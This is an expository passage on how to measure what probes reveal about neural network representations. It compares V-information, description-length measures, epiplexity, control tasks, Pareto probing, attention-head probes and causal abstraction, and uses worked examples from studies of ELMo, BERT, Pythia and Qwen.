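The expected code length is n × H_V(Y | R) plus the excess loss of every probe used to encode the labels. V-information leaves out this excess loss. For ELMo's context-free layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted Hewitt and Liang's random control tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173, because the probe had to memorise an arbitrary tag for each word. ELMo's two contextual layers had nearly equal accuracies, and their order changed with the random seed, but their code lengths were clearly different, at 96 and 115 kilobits.

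### How the ranking can flip

Both held-out loss and code length depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Each input is a string of random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain secret positions are 1. They compare two representations, a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong and the raw string.

Suppose the string has 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that knows the error rate leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty with the noisy copy, however many examples it has seen. With the raw string, each example gives one linear equation about which positions matter. A probe that solves these equations can predict almost nothing until it has about 100 independent ones, and then it predicts every label. (A linear softmax probe could not learn this rule, for the same reason that it fails on exclusive-or.)

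| Training examples | Loss, noisy copy | Loss, raw string | Code length, noisy copy | Code length, raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0 | 234 | 100 |

The code for the raw string stops growing at 100 bits, the length needed to learn the 100 secret bits. At 150 examples, the two criteria rank the representations differently. The raw string is already better for any future prediction, but its code is still longer because it includes the early mistakes. The code lengths cross only at about 213 examples.

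The same happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST digits: raw pixels, the compressed code of an autoencoder trained on MNIST, and the last hidden layer of a network trained on other images. The autoencoder's code had the lowest loss with 60 labelled digits (0.70, against 0.88 for the other network and 1.54 for pixels) but the highest with 31,936 (0.13, against 0.05 and 0.10).

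*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* reports a reversal between two much larger image networks, SwAV and MSN. SwAV's probe was slightly more accurate than MSN's with the full set of labels (76% against 74%) but far less accurate with three labelled images per class (37% against 63%). The study separates the error caused by limits on what the probe can read from the error caused by training it on finite data. Finite data used to matter less, but it has been the largest source of error since SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020. V-information therefore leaves out much of the probe error for recent image encoders.

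The best probe can also depend on the dataset's size, since small probes tend to do better when data are scarce. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* lets the online code switch between probes of different sizes, so that a representation isn't penalised because its probe suits only one dataset size.

### Fixing a target loss

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε in advance and measuring what it costs to reach it. They define two measures:

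surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …,

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

Surplus description length is the area between the loss-data curve and a target loss, and sample complexity is the number of training examples at which the curve reaches that target. Neither depends on how much data the researcher has, but if there is too little data to reach the target, the researcher can only compute a lower bound.

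They tested this with part-of-speech tags and ELMo's three layers, with a target of 0.1 nats.

| | Context-free layer | First contextual layer | Second contextual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 461 examples | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Code length with 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss with 474,838 examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Code length with 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
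| Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

By code length, the context-free layer is best with 461 examples and worst with 474,838. With 461 examples, no layer reaches the target, so the new measures give only lower bounds. The sample complexities are coarse because the tested dataset sizes seem to have roughly doubled at each step. The second contextual layer, for example, may need anywhere between 237,967 and 474,838 examples.

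The ranking still depends on an arbitrary choice, now that of the target loss ε. With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw string needs about 103 examples and has a surplus of about 89 bits, while the noisy copy never reaches the target. With a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy succeeds immediately and the raw string still needs about 100 examples. Whitney and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the choice is explicit and an engineer often knows what loss is good enough. For research, they suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

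Setting ε to the lowest achievable loss is risky because the surplus may then grow without limit as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues state that it is bounded, but Pimentel and Cotterell argue that it is not if the probe's parameters are continuous. The earlier approximation for excess loss, p/(2n) nats for a probe with p parameters, supports Pimentel and Cotterell. Summed over N examples, it is about (p/2) ln N, so a linear probe with 769 parameters adds about 885 nats every time the dataset grows tenfold. The secret positions in the bit string are an exception because a finite number of bits specifies them completely. Setting ε above the lowest achievable loss avoids the problem.

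Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a target by using the trained model's own test loss:

excess description length = online code length − n × final test loss.

A researcher can compute this measure from an ordinary training log and a test set. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the generalizable information that training has moved from the data into the model. They want to use it to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The measure is about zero for random labels, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples.

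Excess description length doesn't rank representations, because a low value can mean either that learning was easy or that it failed. For the raw string, it is almost zero after 50 examples, when the probe still can't predict anything, and 100 bits after 500 examples. For the noisy copy, it is zero throughout, because the probe has nothing to learn.

### Epiplexity

A similar calculation can describe a dataset without any labels or probe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define the information in data for an observer with limited computing time. Let X be a whole dataset and consider every program P that can assign a probability to X, and generate samples, within T steps. The best program P* minimises

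(length of P in bits) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the cost of describing the program plus the cost of describing the data with its help. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = length of P*,

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity is the structure the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. They have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A million alternating zeros and ones have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy.

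Deterministic computation can't increase Shannon entropy, but it can increase time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n for an observer restricted to polynomial time. The output's epiplexity stays close to constant, so this computation creates apparent randomness without structure.

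One experiment used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure too. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Transformers were trained to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a random start, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

| Rule | Next state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
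|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | opposite of left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | medium | high |

In all three cases, the starting row determines the final one, so an observer with unlimited computing power could predict it with certainty. Rule 15 is easy to predict because it does little more than shift the row. Rules 30 and 54 have the same formula with "left" and "centre" swapped, but the models made no progress on rule 30 and kept improving on rule 54.

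Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways. A program that simulates all 48 steps is short but may exceed the time limit. The best program within the limit can then be a longer one that stores the patterns and the outcomes of their collisions. In that case, the observer has to learn more than is in the program that generated the data.

A follow-up experiment on rule 54 supports this explanation. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose with compute. Above a certain amount of compute, working through the rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They infer from the description lengths that the model had learned the short simulation.

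One method of estimating epiplexity adds up the amounts by which the loss during training exceeds the final model's loss. This sum is nearly the same as excess description length. The method then searches for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description for a given compute budget. The estimate is heuristic because the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound. A more rigorous method trains a student model on samples from a teacher and adds up the divergences between the two models. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives values several times smaller, but it ranks datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train representations directly.

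A probe's cross-entropy corresponds to time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that remains unpredictable. Epiplexity measures how much a learner must absorb to predict that well, and it doesn't require choosing a property of the data first. When Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity, the time limit covers finding the model as well as running it, whereas V-information restricts only the finished decoder.

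Whether a high value is desirable depends on the measure. Whitney and colleagues prefer representations with a low surplus, because probes learn from them easily. Finzi and colleagues look for training data with high epiplexity, on the theory that a model can reuse the structure it learns, though they caution that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task.

### What each measure fixes and counts

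| Measure | Held fixed | Cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| V-information | family of decoders | uncertainty left by the best decoder |
| Bayesian mutual information | predictors, prior and examples seen | uncertainty left after learning from those examples |
| Online code length | learning algorithm and number of labels | all losses during learning, including unavoidable ones |
| Surplus description length | learning algorithm and target loss | losses above the target |
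| ε sample complexity | learning algorithm and target loss | examples needed to reach the target |
| Excess description length | learning algorithm and number of examples | losses above the final model's test loss |
| Epiplexity | dataset and computing time | length of the best program that fits the time limit |

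## Should a probe measure information content or ease of extraction?

The dispute over what probes should measure goes back to a question Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019: when a probe predicts part of speech well, does the representation encode part of speech, or "has the probe just learned the task"? They noted that a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation, so a high score is compatible with both explanations. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

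### Control tasks and memorisation

Hewitt and Liang measured the probe's ability to learn with their control tasks, in which every word type has a fixed random tag. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The table gives the accuracy on real tags and on control tags, and the difference between the two (selectivity), for ELMo's first contextual layer.

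| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that typical probes were much bigger than necessary, and that dropout, the most popular way to limit their complexity, did not reliably help. They did not insist on linear probes for every task. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% at finding the word that each word depends on, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, so the simpler probe seems unable to extract some of the syntax in ELMo.

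In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues called the original question a false dichotomy, because a probe that learns a task from R can only use information in R. They also objected to the control tasks. A control task always gives a word the same tag, even an ambiguous word like *love*, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

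The two groups also disagreed about one kind of error. The probe with 1,000 hidden units often labelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining two separate cues, a plural ending and a proper noun, into a distinction of its own. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe was less likely to mislead because it was more accurate overall. This doesn't really answer the objection, because the accuracies differ by only 0.1 points and Hewitt and Liang were asking what caused the errors, not how many there were.

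Li and colleagues found a more damaging problem for control tasks, which is that the representation can help with them too. One of their probes prompts GPT-2 for the tag. It predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes they tested, although their other experiments suggested that it learned the least by itself.

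Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which is more than these results support. Controls are more convincing when they target a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will restore the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

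### Two conclusions from one theorem

If a layer keeps all the information in the input, as Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for the last token of many language models, it contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that looking for syntax in such a layer is "nonsensical" if the aim is to measure mutual information, because we already know the answer. Hewitt and colleagues accepted the theorem in 2021 but concluded instead that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

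The second conclusion better fits how researchers use probes. They usually want to compare layers, or a trained network with an untrained one, but mutual information gives all of these the same score if they are lossless. Information content is still an open question in some cases. For example, a causal model's vector for a word in mid-sentence can't reflect the words that follow.

Pimentel and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2020, when they accepted that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They ended by urging researchers to study ease of extraction instead of probe size or information content. But they thought ease of extraction still needed a definition, and knew of no attempt to define it except possibly V-information. Counting a probe's layers would not measure it, since a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate practically any function.

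Two years later they adopted V-information themselves in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022), which describes the goal of probing as finding out how much information one can extract from a representation. Both sides had thus settled on ease of extraction, at least in the form that V-information can express, but not on which decoders V should include. Measures that account for how hard the task is to learn are an alternative, but they also require a choice of probe.

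### The choice of V

Whether a probe measures information content or ease of extraction can change which of two representations scores higher. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two random bits. One representation is the pair of bits, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Decoders in V | V-information from the noisy copy | V-information from the pair |
|---|---|---|
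| Linear | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Networks with a hidden layer | 0.53 | 1 |

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second contextual layer with an untrained network that received the same context-free word embeddings. ELMo's layer had higher part-of-speech accuracy with a linear probe (96.6% against 96.3%), while the untrained network had higher accuracy with a probe that had one hidden layer (97.1% against 97.0%). These differences may be too small to trust, but if they are real, the two probes support opposite conclusions about whether training made part of speech more accessible.

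Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, to be chosen on grounds outside V-information theory, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct V. One of their examples is an earlier proposal that syntax trees appear in a representation as squared distances between word vectors, after a linear transformation. Later researchers suggested that a curved space or a similarity measure inspired by attention fits better. Under this approach, a failed probe counts against a specific claim about the encoding. However, a researcher can keep revising the hypothesis until some probe succeeds, so a success is stronger evidence if the researcher fixed V in advance and the same V fails on an untrained network.

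Another rule is to prefer the simplest probes. The original argument for linear probes was that a network's last layer usually feeds a linear classifier, so information must be linearly accessible by then. Earlier layers feed non-linear components, so their information doesn't need to be linearly accessible.

Simplicity also can't be the only criterion. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, task and representation. They penalised the size of the weight matrix in half of them and capped its rank in the other half, which limits how many directions in the vector a probe can use. When they tightly restricted the size of the weights, one-hot vectors gave the best results in all five languages. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT at every weight size. A one-hot vector makes the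 word's identity trivial to read, and a very simple probe can't use much else. Judging by simplicity alone would therefore rank one-hot vectors above BERT as representations of grammar, even though they only identify the word.

### Scoring a range of complexities

Choosing the most accurate probe regardless of complexity is also a problem, because it amounts to building the best possible part-of-speech tagger. Pimentel and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how well probes of different complexity perform on a representation.

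The area depends on where the complexity scale ends. Suppose probes on representation A reach 85% accuracy at a complexity of 0.1 and do no better at higher complexity, while probes on representation B reach 60% at 0.1 and 95% at 0.4.

| Highest complexity allowed | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1.615 | 1.700 |

A scores higher on the shorter scale and B on the longer one, although the probes are the same. The two curves would show that A is better for simple probes and B for complex ones, and Pimentel and colleagues advise against publishing the area without the curves.

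They also used a measure of complexity that naturally falls between 0 and 1. They shuffled the labels in the training data and recorded how accurately the same kind of probe could memorise them. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, and only accuracy on the training data counts.

On this scale, random word vectors scored 0.39 for English dependency parsing, almost as much as fastText (0.40), while one-hot vectors scored 0.32. Random and one-hot vectors both identify only the word, so the difference can't come from information content. It may arise because the probe could adjust the one-hot vectors during training, which might also have helped it memorise shuffled labels.

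Pareto probing makes the role of probe complexity explicit, but researchers still have to choose how to measure it. A weight penalty, a rank limit and a memorisation test can order the same probes differently. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure will affect the findings.

### Probes that copy part of the network

The architectural bottleneck principle bases the choice of V on the network's architecture. To measure how much information a component could extract, the probe should have the same structure as that component. At the last layer of a language model, this usually means a linear probe with a softmax, which is a better justification for linear probes than their simplicity.

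Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. For each word, a head computes attention weights that determine how much it takes from every other word. Their probe is a new head of the same size, with two trainable matrices. They interpret its attention weights as predictions of which word each word depends on. The probability of a dependency tree is the product of the weights along its branches, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

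In "dogs bark", the main verb is *bark*, and *dogs* depends on it. Suppose the probe gives *dogs* a weight of 0.8 on *bark* and 0.2 on being the root (the top of the tree). It gives *bark* a weight of 0.7 on being the root and 0.3 on *dogs*. Since only one word can be the root, there are two possible trees:

*bark* as root: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56,

*dogs* as root: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The correct tree has probability 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90, which corresponds to 0.15 bits. Longer sentences have too many trees to list, but a formula based on determinants gives the sum.

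English sentences in their data contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The table shows the best layer of each model.

| Model | Layer | Information an attention head could extract | Share of the 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

A single attention head in BERT could thus read nearly all the syntax. When they forced the probe's two matrices to be equal, as in some earlier distance-based probes, the best English result was only 23 bits. Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated what an attention head could read. An untrained network of the same design gave much lower values. The shares are less certain than they appear, because the 31.2 bits come from the best deep probe trained and are probably an underestimate.

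This is the least arbitrary of the four rules, and it keeps layers comparable because every transformer layer has the same kind of head. But a researcher still has to pick the component. A single head is only one of the components that use a layer's output, and the heads and feed-forward blocks above that layer can together compute far more than one head can. If the probe copied everything above the layer, V would be much larger and the result could again come close to mutual information. The rule gives a clear answer about a particular component, which is a narrower question than how accessible syntax is to the network as a whole.

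### Could a small probe have learned the task by itself?

Another defense of a probe is that it is too small to have learned the task on its own. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for probes that predict the answers to reasoning problems from a language model's last layer. Each probe consists of a linear classifier, a few trainable marker tokens and a small change to the model's word embeddings.

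They assume that the N labels are independent coin tosses and that the model has no information about them. Anything that the probe's predictions have in common with the labels must then be stored in its trained parameters. If these can store P bits,

I(labels; predictions) ≤ P.

The labels contain N bits in total, so at least N − P bits of uncertainty remain after seeing the predictions. Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to the error rate, turns this into a limit on the expected training accuracy a:

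h(a) ≥ 1 − P/N,

where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. A standard inequality then gives the simpler limit

a ≤ ½ + √( (ln 2 / 2) × P/N ).

A probe with 0.1 bits of capacity per example can reach at most 69% accuracy by memorising. At 0.72 bits or more per example, this limit is 100%, so it cannot rule out memorisation at any accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of each logic puzzle, so the limit has an effect only if P is below about 14,400 bits. But Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 coordinates, so for two labels the linear classifier alone has 7,168 weights, which could store about 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. The effective capacity may be much lower, but it would have to be at most about 2 bits per weight for the limit to matter, even without counting the changes to the embeddings.

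A more basic difficulty is that the bound assumes random labels, while the answers to logic puzzles follow rules. A rule can be much shorter than the list of answers it produces. The rule for exclusive-or takes a few bits to write down and labels any number of examples. A probe with a small budget could therefore learn the task by finding a short rule, which is what Hewitt and Liang worried about. The bound limits only memorisation, which a test on new examples already detects, because random labels memorised in training don't help with new puzzles.

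Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialised model is better evidence. In most tasks, a probe on that model did little better than guessing, and they conclude that the pretrained model's knowledge explains the high scores. The exception is MuseD, a set of deduction problems in which the probe chooses among four possible relations between two terms.

| Difficulty of MuseD | Guessing | Random model | Pretrained model |
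|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 35% | 89% |
| Medium | 25% | 55% | 100% |
| Low | 25% | 57% | 100% |

On the easier problems, the probe got more than half the answers right from an untrained model with random weights. Some of the pretrained model's score could therefore come from the probe, but the gap of over 40 points between the two models must come from pretraining. This gap is a difference in ease of extraction, since a network with random weights can also preserve all the information in its input.

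### Usable information that the network does not use

Even if everyone agreed on V, a probe would measure what a decoder can extract, which may differ from what the network uses. Suppose a network copies the third letter of each word into one coordinate, and every later layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. A linear probe could read the letter perfectly from that coordinate, but deleting the coordinate would not change the network's output.

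Pimentel and colleagues found a less artificial case when they put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the same formula for trees, without further training. None of the heads produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees, although a newly trained head could extract 90% of the information. BERT might spread syntax over several heads, with each using a part of it. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses the trees at all. The researchers describe their measure as an upper bound on what a head uses, and say they don't know how loose it is.

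The reasoning models show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues compared a probe's predictions, made right after the model read a problem, with the answers the model gave after writing out its reasoning. The probe was more accurate on 10 of 16 tasks. On the hardest true-or-false house puzzles, the best further-trained model beat the base model by 30 points in its written answers but by only 2 points in probe accuracy. Part of the gap may arise because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples of each task and the base model was not.

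They also tested whether the probe's confidence in the right answer predicted that the model would give it. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems with two possible answers, the AUROC was 0.50 before the model started reasoning, no better than chance, and 0.95 afterwards. The probe could find some information about the answer at the start (it was right about 61% of the time with the base model), but whether the probe was right did not predict whether the model would be.

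### Causal tests also need a V

A researcher can test whether a network uses some information by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this idea. It tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* found that this approach raises the same question as probing.

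One of its tests uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, and it outputs the other name. The test runs as follows:

1. Apply a reversible function, the alignment map, to the network's hidden state.
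2. Replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another sentence, in which the first person is the giver.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on test sentences that succeed. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this accuracy and usually require the map to be linear.

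Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the test is uninformative. If a network solves the task, keeps its inputs distinct in every layer and meets some milder conditions, it can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm that solves the task. The reason is much the same as for mutual information. A hidden state that identifies the input contains everything needed to compute the algorithm's variables, so a sufficiently complicated map can make every swap have the right effect.

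In the experiments, flexible maps succeeded even when the network could not do the task. They reached 100% on the sentence test with untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. For the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

The choice of map also affected which layers of a network seemed to contain a variable. Small networks were trained to decide whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both differed. With linear maps, the alignment got much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the results of the comparisons are mainly available earlier. With non-linear maps, every layer aligned almost perfectly.

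The theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, one algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first vector into its internal variable, stayed near 50% with every map they tried. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. Held-out tests and limits on the map's size can still make a causal test informative, but the researcher has to justify those limits, just as with a probe.

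As the largest Pythia model learned the sentence task, maps with only one or two layers became sufficient. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Testing only the eight-layer map would not have shown this progress, because that map was already nearly perfect before training began.
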